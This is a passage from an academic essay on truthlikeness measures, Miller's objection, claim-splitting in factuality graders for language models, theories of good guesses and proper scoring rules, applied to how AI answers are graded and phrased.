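3. Popper's principle forbids this. It also forbids a wrong state at exactly M, since ruling that out would leave the average unchanged. Every wrong state must therefore be further away than M.
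4. A false statement leaves only wrong states open, so its average is more than M. It is further from the truth than the empty statement, which is the worst of the true ones.

No false statement could then be closer to the truth than any true one, however uninformative the true one was. In the weather example, M is 1.5 and "hot, rainy and still" is 1 away from the truth, so averaging conflicts with Popper's principle. The two can agree if every wrong state is equally far from the truth, but then all false statements are equally far from the truth too.

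Zwart and Franssen (2007), in *An impossibility theorem for verisimilitude*, had reached a similar conclusion using Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, which shows that no method of combining voters' rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. They treated content and likeness as two rankings to combine on an equal footing, and proved that no procedure of the kind they considered can combine them. Oddie objects that their definitions leave out central examples of both approaches, including Popper's account and Tichý's. On the content side, his result assumes only Popper's principle about true statements, but it also depends on his three principles about likeness, and a defender of Niiniluoto's measure can reject the first of those.

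For grading answers, Popper's principle about true statements seems harder to give up than Oddie's first principle, because a speaker should not lose marks for correctly ruling something out. This favours something like Niiniluoto's measure. The choice of measure matters less for plain lists of claims, since Cevolani and Festa prove that averaging also respects Popper's principle when both statements simply list true traits, as "hot" and "hot and rainy" do. The measures differ mainly on ranges and statements containing "or", which careful speakers often use when unsure.

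### Miller's objection

All these measures count the traits that an answer gets wrong, so their results depend on which traits one counts. David Miller, the other philosopher who proved that Popper's definition fails, used this dependence to make what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "single most powerful and influential argument" against the likeness approach.

Miller introduces two words for the weather. A day is *minnesotan* if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and *arizonan* if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Saying whether a day is hot, minnesotan and arizonan describes the weather as completely as saying whether it is hot, rainy and windy. For example, someone who hears that the day is hot and minnesotan can work out that it is rainy.

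| State | Errors in the old traits | The same state in the new traits | Errors in the new traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The order of the three false answers has reversed. A statement's closeness to the truth therefore seems to depend on the choice of words, even though whether it is true does not.

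The old traits can be defined from the new ones in the same logical form as the new from the old, since a day is rainy if and only if it is hot exactly when it is minnesotan. The "if and only if" in the new traits' definitions therefore doesn't show that they are artificial, because someone who had grown up with them could make the same objection to the old ones.

One serious reply is that some properties are more fundamental than others. On this view, heat, rain and wind are real features of the world, while being minnesotan just combines two unlike conditions. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that developed science would tell us which properties are genuine. Until then, it would be hard to estimate how close any theory is to the truth. If closeness is measured by heat, rain and wind, a person who knows only that it is raining can be sure that "cold, rainy and windy" is closer to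 the truth than "cold, dry and windy", whatever the temperature and wind. If the new traits might be the genuine ones, the person can't be sure even of that. A defender could answer that evidence can also bear on which properties are genuine, for example by showing which ones are involved in cause and effect. People could then divide their credence among the candidates.

Tichý denied instead that the two descriptions express the same statements, because he held that what a state is depends partly on its relations to the other states. "Cold, rainy and windy" is one step from the truth among the old states, while "cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan" is three steps away among the new ones, so they can't be the same state. This removes the contradiction, but it means that two groups of forecasters could make corresponding forecasts about the same sky, with one group close to the truth and the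 other far from it, and neither could say that the other had counted wrongly. To avoid that result, a defender probably has to return to the first reply, that some sets of traits are better than others.

The problem arises with ordinary words as well as invented ones. Suppose a woman was born in 1850 and died in 1900, at age 50. One answer says she was born in 1860 and died in 1910, and another says she was born in 1860 and died in 1900. If we count the years of birth and death, the first answer has two errors and the second has one. If we count the year of birth and the age at death, the first has one error, because she still dies at 50, and the second has two. Neither the year of death nor the age at death seems more fundamental, and a reader who can subtract seems to learn the same thing whichever one an answer gives.

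A more practical solution is to let the question determine the target. Niiniluoto (2021), in *Approaching probabilistic laws*, takes the target to be the most informative truth that a chosen language can express, and allows the choice to suit the problem. Someone who asks how long the woman lived wants the number 50, and the first answer gets it right. Closeness to the truth then depends on the question. This may disappoint a philosopher who hoped to show that science as a whole is approaching the truth, but it is much less of a problem for a grader, as long as the question is specific.

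### Counting correct claims

Many graders of language models score answers to broad requests, such as a request for a biography. A common method splits the model's text into short claims, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and divides the number of supported claims by the total. *FactCorrector* (2026) states this formula and its assumption that a text breaks up into units that each convey one piece of information and are either true or false.

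Miller's objection applies to this score. "She was born in 1860 and died in 1910" contains two false claims and scores 0. "She was born in 1860 and died at the age of 50" conveys essentially the same information but scores 0.5, because the age is correct.

Even with the wording fixed, the score depends on how the grader splits the text. Suppose a text contains one false claim and the true claim that someone was a Polish-born physicist and chemist who won two Nobel Prizes. A grader who leaves the true claim whole gives the text 1 out of 2, while one who splits it into four gives the text 4 out of 5. Existing tools also split texts differently. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), FActScore, a tool designed for biographies, extracts statements that each contain a single piece of information. SAFE, a later tool, rewrites vague references and drops claims it classes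 as irrelevant, and VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that FActScore's results change with the splitting method, and that a method that produces higher scores does not necessarily split the text better.

Splitting a text as finely as possible can change what it claims. "According to the ministry, exports may have fallen" can easily become "exports fell". *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitting in the style of FActScore often goes too far and weakens this kind of qualification. In its tests, such splitting raised the accuracy of an automatic fact-checker in three of four comparisons, but made it worse at ranking claims in all four. Leaving claims whole preserves the context, but then, as *TriQua* (2026) notes, the grader loses the fine detail, and one wrong date can make a long and otherwise correct sentence count as false.

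Romero (2026), in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, shows that averaging claims in stages can give very different scores depending on how they are grouped. If three claims deserve scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 0.375, while starting with the last two gives 0.625. Romero instead fixes a list of distinct elementary claims in advance and averages the whole list at once, which gives 0.5 however the claims are grouped. Claims can also be weighted by relevance so that an irrelevant claim doesn't affect the score, but a relevant minor truth can still make up for an important error.

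A fixed list doesn't determine how heavily to penalise a near miss. Romero compares an answer that gets one quantity exactly right and another completely wrong with an answer that is 60% off on both. The first answer scores higher, 0.50 to 0.40, if the penalty is proportional to the error, but the second scores higher, 0.64 to 0.50, if the penalty is proportional to the square of the error. Romero does not think the idea of agreement with the facts gives a reason to prefer either penalty, and recommends checking whether the ranking stays the same when the penalty changes.

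The share of supported claims, or precision, also doesn't reflect how much an answer says. "Hot" scores 1, and so does "hot, rainy and windy". *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore adds recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer covers, and takes the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. If we apply this to the weather example, "hot" has perfect precision but covers one of the three facts, so it scores 0.5. "Hot, rainy and still" gets two of its three claims right and covers two of the three facts, so it scores 0.67. This common grading method thus ranks a false statement above a vaguer true one, as theories of truthlikeness often do.

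To get meaningful scores, a grader should therefore write a list of claims based on the question before seeing any answers, then mark every answer against that list. Where that isn't possible, it would help to split the answers into claims in a second way and check whether the ranking of the models changes. If it does, the difference between the models may come more from how their answers were split than from what the answers contain.

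### Estimating closeness without knowing the truth

A grader can measure an answer against a reference, although the reference may be wrong. In one of Romero's examples, the true value of a quantity is 100 but a faulty instrument reads 110, so a claim of 110 gets full marks and the correct claim gets 0.9. A speaker who is unsure of the answer has no reference to measure against. Critics have therefore argued that truthlikeness is useless in practice, because only people who already know the truth can measure it, and they don't need it.

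Niiniluoto's reply, which also dates from 1977, is that they can estimate it by working out expected truthlikeness, the credence-weighted average from the planets example. The formula is:

ETL(A given e) = Σᵢ TL(A given Cᵢ) × P(Cᵢ given e)

Here A is the statement, e is the speaker's evidence, and C₁, C₂ and so on are the possible answers. TL(A given Cᵢ) is how truthlike A would be if Cᵢ were the true answer, and P(Cᵢ given e) is the speaker's credence in Cᵢ given e. If distances are used instead of truthlikeness, the best statement is the one with the lowest total.

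The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple logical setting in which these estimates get arbitrarily close to the actual degree of truthlikeness, provided examples of every kind of thing that exists eventually turn up. Along the way, learning something true can still move a person's beliefs further from the truth. Suppose someone believes there are either 7 planets or 100, when there are 8, and then learns that there are more than 7. They now believe there are 100, and the average distance from the truth has risen from 46.5 to 92.

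The formula needs a measure of truthlikeness, so the dispute about measures affects what a speaker should say. Suppose a forecaster is certain that tomorrow will be hot and rainy, and has a credence of 0.7 that it will be windy. With averaging, adding "and windy" gives an expected distance of 0.3, because there is a 30% chance of getting one trait wrong. Leaving the wind out gives 0.5. Under averaging, then, the forecaster should mention the wind, as they should at any credence above 0.5. The same holds for every other independent trait, even if the speaker ends up with a long description that is almost certainly false somewhere.

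Niiniluoto's measure, with equal weights, leads to different advice. If the forecaster says "hot, rainy and windy", the score is 5/24 if the day turns out still and 0 if it is windy. "Hot and rainy" scores 1/24 either way. Mentioning the wind therefore gives a better expected score only if the forecaster is more than 80% confident that the day will be windy. Doubling the weight on the nearest distance relative to the sum raises this threshold to about 89%. The choice of measure thus determines how confident a speaker should be before adding a detail, and the idea of closeness alone does not determine whether that threshold should be 50%, 80% or 89%.

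## Levi's rule and good guesses: trading truth against information

Expected truthlikeness needs a measure of how far apart the possible answers are, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Another approach, which needs no such measure, is to assign one value to accepting an answer if it is true and another if it is false, then choose the answer with the highest expected value. Both values depend on how much the answer rules out. Philosophers call such values *epistemic utilities* because they count only gains and losses in knowledge, not practical stakes such as money or safety.

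### Hempel's and Levi's epistemic utilities

Carl Hempel made an early proposal of this kind in 1960. In it, accepting a true statement gains its content, and accepting a false one loses the same amount. If P is the credence in the statement, the expected value is content × P − content × (1 − P), or content × (2P − 1). This is positive whenever P is above 0.5, so a person who considers statements one at a time should accept anything more likely than not. But in a fair lottery with 2,000 tickets, each ticket has a 99.95% chance of losing. The person would accept that each ticket will lose, although one of them must win.

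Isaac Levi avoided this result in *Gambling with Truth* (1967) by having a person choose a single answer to a single question. Suppose the question has *n* possible answers, and answer A leaves *m* of them open. For Levi, accepting A is worth 1 − *q·m/n* if A is true and −*q·m/n* if it is false, so every open possibility carries a small charge either way. The expected value is:

P(A) × (1 − *q·m/n*) + (1 − P(A)) × (−*q·m/n*) = P(A) − *q·m/n*

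The number *q* runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much risk of error a person will accept to gain information. At 0, only probability counts. A contradiction leaves no possibility open, so its value is 0. If *q* were above 1, that would be higher than the value of the true but uninformative answer that leaves every possibility open.

A simple rule follows. Ruling out one more possible answer with credence *p* lowers P(A) by *p* and lowers the charge by *q/n*. The change is worth making if *p* is less than *q/n*. A person should therefore reject every possible answer whose credence is below *q/n* and accept that the truth is among the rest. (If a credence is exactly *q/n*, Levi would leave that possibility open.)

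In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs* (2023), the philosopher Mattias Skipper imagines a race in which Ajax has a 60% chance of winning, Benji 18%, Cody 14%, Dusty 6% and Ember 2%. Levi's formula gives the following values, with the best answer for each *q* in bold.

| Answer | Probability | *q* = 0.05 | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.8 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ajax" | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 | **0.40** |
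| "Ajax or Benji" | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.58 | **0.46** | 0.38 |
| "Ajax, Benji or Cody" | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.80 | **0.62** | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| "any but Ember" | 0.98 | 0.94 | **0.82** | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| "one of the five" | 1.00 | **0.95** | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

At *q* = 0.05 the threshold is 0.01. No horse's probability is below that, so the speaker suspends judgement. At *q* = 1 the threshold is 0.2, and the speaker rules out every horse except Ajax.

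The threshold can't exceed 1/*n*, which is the average credence of the possible answers. At least one answer always reaches the average, so Levi's rule, unlike Hempel's, never rejects them all. But the same limit makes even the boldest speaker quite cautious, so that they will never say "heads" about a fair coin.

### How the question divides up the possibilities

If fifteen entrants with almost no chance of winning join the race, the chances of the original five hardly change, but *n* rises from 5 to 20, and the threshold at *q* = 1 drops from 0.2 to 0.05. The speaker who had said "Ajax" now has to say "Ajax, Benji, Cody or Dusty".

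Changing the question can also produce answers that together favor a less likely option over a more likely one. *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern 2021) describes a student, Latif, choosing between four law schools. Based on earlier applicants with the same choice, the chances are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. Take a speaker with *q* = 0.85. If someone asks where Latif will go, the threshold is about 0.21, so the speaker says "Yale or Harvard". If someone asks whether he will go to Yale, there are only two possible answers and the threshold is 0.425, so the speaker says "no". Together, these answers imply that Latif will go to Harvard, which is less likely than his going to Yale.

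Levi acknowledged that what a person should accept depends on the question. This seems reasonable for a scientist choosing between three rival hypotheses, since the inquiry supplies the list of possible answers. A chatbot often has to draw up the list itself. If a user asks who wrote an anonymous poem, the list might contain three likely candidates or every poet of the period, and on Levi's rule the longer list makes it harder for the system to rule anyone out.

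### Which guesses sound natural

Dorst and Mandelkern studied guesses, the answers people give when they aren't certain. If someone asks where Latif will go, "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses. "Not Yale" is a strange guess, although it is much more probable than "Yale" (62% against 38%). "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is also strange, even though it is slightly more probable than "Yale or Harvard" (70% against 68%).

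Dorst and Mandelkern draw several patterns from such cases, partly following the philosopher Ben Holguín. A good guess may be less likely than not, and may leave any number of possible answers open. But it can't include one possible answer and leave out a more probable one, as "Harvard" and "Yale or Stanford" do. It also can't add irrelevant information, as "Yale, and it's cold in London today" does. What counts as a good guess also depends on the question, so "No" is a fine guess when the question is whether Latif will go to Yale.

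They explain the patterns with a formula that multiplies where Levi subtracted. A false guess is worth 0, and a true one is worth J raised to the power of its specificity S, the share of the possible answers that it excludes. The expected value of a guess A is then:

P(A) × J^S(A)

The parameter J, which is at least 1, sets how much specificity counts. If J is 1, specificity doesn't count at all. As J grows, a guess's specificity can make up for a lower probability.

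| Guess | Probability | Specificity | Value at J = 2 | Value at J = 5 | Value at J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yale" | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 1.27 | **2.45** |
| "Yale or Harvard" | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.96 | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" | 0.88 | 0.25 | **1.05** | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| "one of the four" | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "not Yale" | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.15 |

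The best guess is "one of the four" when J is below 1.67, "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" from 1.67 to 2.80, "Yale or Harvard" from 2.80 to 10.25, and "Yale" above that. "Not Yale" is never best. It is as specific as "Yale, Harvard or Stanford", since both leave three schools open, but it is less probable because it includes the least likely school instead of the likeliest.

Levi's rule also excludes "not Yale" as an answer to the four-way question, but it can't produce "Yale", because Harvard's 30% is above the highest possible threshold of 25%. Dorst and Mandelkern find another fault in how Levi's formula ranks answers below the top one. If the question is whether Latif will go to Yale, "yes" has a value of 0.38 − *q*/2, which is negative when *q* is above 0.76. A contradiction has a value of 0, so "he will and he won't" then ranks above "he will". Their own formula also gives a contradiction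 0, but it gives every guess that might be true a higher score.

Dorst and Mandelkern use these lower rankings to explain a result from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. They asked people which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable than the first, but 85% chose it. On Dorst and Mandelkern's account, people were rating the two statements as guesses. If a bank teller who fits Linda's description has an 80% chance of being active in the movement, the longer statement is the better guess at any J above 2.44.

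### Repairs to the formula

Skipper agrees that good guesses trade probability against specificity but thinks this formula gets the trade wrong. At J = 4, "heads" and "heads or tails" have the same value for a fair coin. For a fair die, naming one number is worth 0.53, naming all six is worth 1, and the best guess, worth about 1.06, names exactly four numbers. One might expect the speaker to be as indifferent about the die as about the coin, since neither favours any outcome.

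The other objection uses a case like the race with added outsiders. Suppose Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning a golf tournament, Phil Mickelson has 1%, and the other players share the last 1%. With J = 5 and only one other player, "Woods" is a better guess than "Woods or Mickelson". If the field grows to 159 players, "Woods or Mickelson" becomes the better guess, because adding Mickelson now hardly makes the guess less specific. Skipper finds it odd that dividing the last 1% among more players should affect which of these two guesses is better.

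Skipper therefore measures specificity by the natural logarithm of *n/m* and otherwise keeps the formula. The value of a guess can then be written as P(A) × (*n/m*)^*k*, where *k* is the logarithm of J. Since *n* is the same for every guess about a given question, the ranking depends only on P(A)/*m*^*k*, and extra players no longer affect it. When *k* is 1, all guesses about a fair coin or die tie, as Skipper wanted. But P(A)/*m* is then the average credence of the possibilities left open, so whenever there is a single favourite, this supposedly neutral speaker names only that one, however weak it is. The speaker will prefer a broader answer only if *k* is below 1.

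After the repair, the ranking still depends partly on how the question divides up the possibilities. Splitting a possibility that both guesses exclude leaves the ranking unchanged, but splitting one that a guess includes, for instance by asking for the winning margin as well as the winner, changes *m* and may change the ranking.

Skipper's measure also rules out some guesses that Dorst and Mandelkern allow. If three horses have chances of 50%, 26% and 24%, no value of J makes "the first or the second" the best guess, so the speaker should name either the favourite alone or all three. Dorst and Mandelkern agree that including one of two nearly equal horses and leaving out the other is odd, but they treat avoiding this as a tendency, not a rule. Skipper's measure has a sharp cut-off, and the guess becomes acceptable once the second horse's chance passes about 27.4%.

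In *Better permissible guesses*, Linnemann and Azhar (2024) drop J. They count a guess as permissible if no other guess is at least as probable and at least as specific, and better in one of these respects. To find the permissible guesses, one takes the most probable guess that leaves one possibility open, then the most probable that leaves two open, and so on. For Latif, these are the guesses in the first four rows of the table above. Choosing among them requires some outside value, such as profit or a person's happiness, to determine when more specificity is worth a loss of probability.

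The least disputable part of the theory is that a system makes a mistake if it answers "Harvard" when it thinks Yale is more likely. This is a mistake on all of these accounts. Whether the system should say "Yale" or "Yale or Harvard" depends on how much it values information relative to truth, which can't be determined from its credences. Linnemann and Azhar add that a speaker can sometimes get a better set of options by thinking harder. Someone who has no idea how many penguins would fit in a kitchen can estimate how many fit in a shoebox, how many shoeboxes fit in a moving box and how many moving boxes fit in the kitchen, then multiply the three estimates.

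### What people prefer

Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), had people rank estimates of uncertain quantities. In one case, they gave people two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and told them the correct number was 159. Yaniv and Foster report in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997) that 90% preferred "140 to 150", although only "50 to 300" contained the correct number.

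Their explanation was that people judge an error against the precision the speaker claimed. They divided the distance from the true value to the range's midpoint by the width of the range, then added a penalty that grows with the width. The midpoint of "140 to 150" is 14 away from the true value and the range is 10 wide, so its relative error is 1.4, compared with 0.06 for "50 to 300". The narrow range still scores better because its smaller width penalty outweighs its larger relative error.

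This result supports a preference for specificity, but it fits Dorst and Mandelkern's formula poorly. They give every false guess a value of 0 and explicitly set closeness to the truth aside. Under their formula, once everyone knows that the number is 159, "140 to 150" should be worth nothing and "50 to 300" should be worth something. People seem to have given the narrow range credit for being nearly right, which the formula does not allow.

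The ranges people produce themselves are also narrow. In the 1997 study, three groups of about 44 people answered 42 general-knowledge questions. One group chose ranges as if talking to a friend, another gave ranges they were 95% confident contained the answer, and the third gave a best guess with a margin of error. The ranges contained the truth in 55%, 43% and 45% of cases respectively. Asking for 95% confidence did not make the ranges significantly wider. The usual explanation is overconfidence, but Yaniv and Foster suggest that people were following the norms of conversation, under which a range indicates roughly how large an error to expect. Both may be true, and we can't tell from hit rates alone how much each contributes.

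Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who chose how precisely to answer often gave answers more precise than their own standard of confidence allowed, especially when they knew little. When they knew so little, any answer that met that standard would have been too vague to be useful. They could avoid this conflict by answering "don't know" when that option was available.

Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, offer another theory, in which a guess is a compressed report of all the speaker's credences. A listener who hears "red or green" infers that red and green are equally likely, and that each is more likely than any other colour by some fixed factor. A good guess leads the listener to credences close to the speaker's own. Quillien and colleagues measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure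 of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another.

Suppose a box holds five red balls, three green, three yellow and one blue, and the listener takes each named colour to be twice as likely as each unnamed one. The divergence is 0.056 for "red", 0.065 for "red or green", 0.046 for "red, green or yellow" and 0.121 for all four colours. "Red or green" does worse than both the shorter guess and the three-colour guess because it wrongly suggests that green is more likely than yellow. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula can't give this pattern, because if it ranks the one-colour guess above the two-colour guess, it must also rank the two-colour guess above the three-colour guess.

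Quillien and colleagues ran four experiments:

- In the first, run in two versions with 38 and 39 people, participants saw boxes of 12 balls in four colours and rated guesses about which colour someone would draw. Simple probability best described about half of them, who gave top marks to guesses that named every colour.
- In the second, 64 people made their own guesses about 13 boxes. In 98% of cases, no other guess was both as short and more probable, compared with 41% expected from random guessing. The share of people making each guess correlated at 0.96 with the compression theory, 0.93 with Dorst and Mandelkern's formula and 0.43 with probability alone.
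- In the third, 36 people read someone else's guess and judged which of two boxes that person had been looking at. Their average judgements correlated at 0.81 with predictions from the guesses in the second experiment.
- In the fourth, 98 people compared pairs of ranges after learning the truth. Told that the UN has 193 members, 76% preferred "165 to 185" to "40 to 300". Yaniv and Foster's model fitted slightly better than the compression theory here, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.87.

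In *Experimenting With Guesses*, a post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, Quillien (2025) discusses a box from the second experiment for which the theories make different predictions. Its four colours had five, three, three and one balls. Most people named either one colour or three, as the compression theory predicts. But Dorst and Mandelkern's formula was the best fit for 27 people and the compression theory for 15, partly because some people always named a single colour, which also took the fewest clicks.

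The experiment did not test Skipper's version, which can produce the same dip. At J = 2.1, it assigns 1.17 to "red", 1.11 to "red or green" and 1.13 to "red, green or yellow". The result is therefore stronger evidence against one formula for the trade-off than against the idea of a trade-off.

The difference between the first two experiments may matter more for judging AI answers. Many people rated the empty guess highly when they were given guesses to rate, but people who made their own guesses rarely named every colour unless all four were equally common. Developers may therefore learn something different from asking people to rate answers than from watching how people answer.

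The third experiment also shows that a vague answer can mislead. People who read that the ball would be "red, green, yellow or blue" inferred that the speaker had seen a box with fairly even numbers of each colour. A system that strongly favours one answer but lists four to be safe may give its listener a less accurate idea of what it thinks than if it had named only that one.

### Is a good guess an honest assertion?

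Dorst and Mandelkern propose that in conversation people should say their best guess about the question at hand. *Assertion is Weak* (Mandelkern and Dorst 2022) defends the idea at length. They hold that people should assert what they believe, but that believing something takes little confidence, sometimes less than 50%.

Williamson, by contrast, holds that one should assert only what one knows. This rule explains why "How do you know?" is a natural reply to a flat statement, and why "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds wrong even though it could easily be true. "I think it's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds fine.

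Mandelkern and Dorst answer with examples of ordinary talk. Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that John will bring Indian food to dinner. When Mark asks what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian. That's his favorite, after all." A host with 98 acceptances for a gala says that 98 guests will come, although the chance that all of them come is only 37% if each has an independent 1% chance of staying away. In their most extreme case, Claire holds 500 of 2,000 lottery tickets and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. When asked who will win, Jill replies, "It'll be Claire," although there is a 75% chance that Claire will lose.

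They also describe a game-show contestant who says they don't know what year the Seven Years' War started. The host tells them to guess, and they say, "The war started in 1760." The statement seems proper, even though the contestant has just denied knowing the answer. A defender of the knowledge requirement can reply that everyone in the studio understood the answer as a guess because the host had asked for one, just as if the contestant had said "my guess is".

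Mandelkern and Dorst anticipate the objection that predictions and guesses are not assertions. They reply that anyone who draws this line needs a way to identify assertions without assuming that they require knowledge. Otherwise, the view that assertion requires knowledge is true only by definition. They don't mind if someone prefers to call their subject "sayings". In earlier work, Dorst and Mandelkern were also open to a mixed view, on which every saying should be a best guess and full assertions should also meet a stricter standard.

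That mixed view fits the idea that speakers are accountable for the truth of what they assert. Mark can't reasonably complain if John brings Chinese food, because he knew Liam was predicting and heard the reason. But if a user asks a chatbot when the Seven Years' War began and it replies "1760", the user can't tell whether the date was recalled or picked as the most likely of several. The war began in 1756, so the user would have a fair complaint. "It was the best guess given my credences" would be a poor defence, because nothing in the reply marked it as a guess.

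Something close to the knowledge requirement therefore seems right for flat statements of fact to people who will rely on them. It can't be the whole standard, because a speaker who is justified but mistaken breaks it without being able to tell, and because it doesn't help speakers choose what to say when they don't know. The guessing accounts help them choose an answer, but not decide how to present it. Dorst and Mandelkern distinguish having a best guess from saying it, and allow practical stakes to affect the latter.

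Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that phrases like "Yale, surely" and "I'd guess Yale, but it's hard to say" indicate how far an answer rests on confidence in its truth and how far on a wish to be informative. A speaker can also report the evidence. The speaker in Latif's case knows that 38% of applicants with the same choice went to Yale and 30% went to Harvard. Reporting these figures tells the listener more than either "Yale" or "Yale or Harvard", and does not depend on a choice of J. But it takes longer, and a speaker whose credences don't come from a table of past cases may have no such figures to report.

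## Scores for degrees of belief, and whether they can reward closeness

A speaker who states a credence for each of Latif's four law schools doesn't have to choose between "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard". But an evaluator can't just mark the credences right or wrong, since they are consistent with Latif going to any of the four. The evaluator needs a *scoring rule*, a formula that compares the stated credences with the true answer. Weather forecasters have long used scoring rules, and some philosophers now use them to measure the accuracy of beliefs.

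### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the Brier score in 1950. If a speaker gives a statement a credence of *x*, the score is (1 − *x*)² when the statement is true and *x*² when it is false. Lower scores are better. For a question with several possible answers, the score is the sum of the squared errors for all of them. The logarithmic score is −ln(*x*), where *x* is the credence in the true answer, and it does not depend on how the speaker divides the remaining credence among the other answers.

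A speaker who half remembers the news about Pluto might give 8 planets a credence of 0.6, 9 planets 0.3, and 7 and 10 planets 0.05 each. There are 8, so the speaker's Brier score is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.0025 + 0.0025, or about 0.26, and the logarithmic score is about 0.51. Certainty in a wrong answer receives a penalty of 2 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

Both scores give a speaker some reason to be informative. Someone who answers every yes/no question with "50%" gets a Brier score of 0.25 each time, while someone who says "90%" and is right nine times in ten averages 0.09. This incentive holds only if the evaluator requires a number for every question, because otherwise the speaker can skip the hard ones.

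### Why honest credences do best

Suppose a speaker has a credence of *p* in a statement but reports *x*. By the speaker's own lights, the expected Brier score is:

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on what the speaker reports. The term before it is 0 when *x* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the speaker expects to do best by reporting exactly *p*. A score with this property is *strictly proper*. For a question with several answers, the same calculation works for each answer separately. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper.

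Absolute error rewards exaggerated confidence, though it looks just as reasonable. The penalty is 1 − *x* if the statement is true and *x* if it is false, so the expected penalty is *p* + *x*(1 − 2*p*). When *p* is above 0.5, this falls steadily as *x* rises. A speaker who is 70% confident expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

Other powers of the error also distort the report. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard's *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules* compares a score that raises the error to the power 1.5 with one that cubes it. A speaker with a credence of 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.84 under the first and about 0.60 under the second. The square is the only power that makes 0.7 the best report.

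Daoust and Côté-Bouchard argue that a concern for accuracy doesn't by itself rule out improper scores. All these formulas give the best mark to full confidence in the truth and the worst to full confidence in a falsehood. Teachers choose marking schemes partly by whether they want to encourage guessing, and perhaps an evaluator could likewise want doctors to be cautious and stockbrokers to be bold. Defenders of proper scores usually answer that an improper score makes beliefs unstable. Lewis and Fallis worry, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, that people could expect to become more accurate by changing their credences without new evidence.

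Whoever is right in that dispute, there is a simpler reason to use proper scores for what a speaker says. Under an improper score, a speaker who wants a good mark has to misreport its confidence, and a listener who doesn't know the formula can't correct for this. A doctor who should be cautious can still act cautiously on an honest 70%. But a proper score doesn't make the speaker's credences good, because a badly informed speaker also expects to score best by reporting what it thinks.

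### Nine planets and nine billion

The plain Brier score gives certainty in "9 planets" and certainty in "9 billion planets" the same score of 2, because in each case the speaker gave no credence to the true answer and full credence to a false one.

Scoring less specific statements as well, such as "there are fewer than 100 planets", might separate them. The philosopher James Joyce suggested something like this in 1998. Kepler thought the earth's orbit was an ellipse, and Copernicus thought it was a circle. Both were wrong, but Joyce argued that Kepler's error would have led him to a greater number of true beliefs than Copernicus's about other things, such as the earth's distance from the sun in different seasons.

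Oddie shows in *What Accuracy Could Not Be* that this fails if every statement counts equally. Each statement corresponds to the set of possible answers that would make it true, and for any two answers, exactly half of these sets contain just one of them. Someone certain of a false answer is therefore wrong about exactly half of the statements, whichever false answer it is. For example, someone who is sure that there is one planet, when there are eight, is wrong about "at least six" but right about "either one or eight". Popper's definition failed for much the same reason.

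Some statements must therefore count for more than others, as the philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace had proposed. Suppose a day is hot and rainy, and the evaluator scores only "hot", "rainy" and their negations, with a weight of a quarter each. Certainty in "hot and dry" gets a penalty of 0.5, and certainty in "cold and dry" gets a penalty of 1. Weights can thus rank people who are certain. Oddie asks whether they can also give sensible results for people who divide their credence.

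### Oddie's theorem

Oddie proposes a principle called Proximity. Suppose a speaker divides their credence among several possible answers. If they moved all of it to the one closest to the truth, their score should not get worse. The principle seems hard to deny, and every measure Oddie considers for the truthlikeness of statements satisfies the corresponding principle.

He proves, under some weak assumptions, that no proper score can satisfy Proximity for the question of whether a day is hot or cold and rainy or dry. He assumes that the score is a weighted sum of penalties for individual statements, and that statements in equivalent positions in the space of possible answers get the same weight. Each penalty must grow with the size of the error, have an upper limit (say 1), and treat errors about truths and falsehoods alike. The proof takes "hot and rainy" as the truth.

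1. A credence of 0.5 must cost less than 0.5. Someone whose credence is 0.5 could claim certainty and have an even chance of paying 0 or 1. A strictly proper score has to make the honest report cheaper than that.
2. Compare a speaker who is certain of "hot and dry" with one who is evenly divided between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy". Each of these states gets one trait wrong, so Proximity requires the certain speaker to do at least as well.
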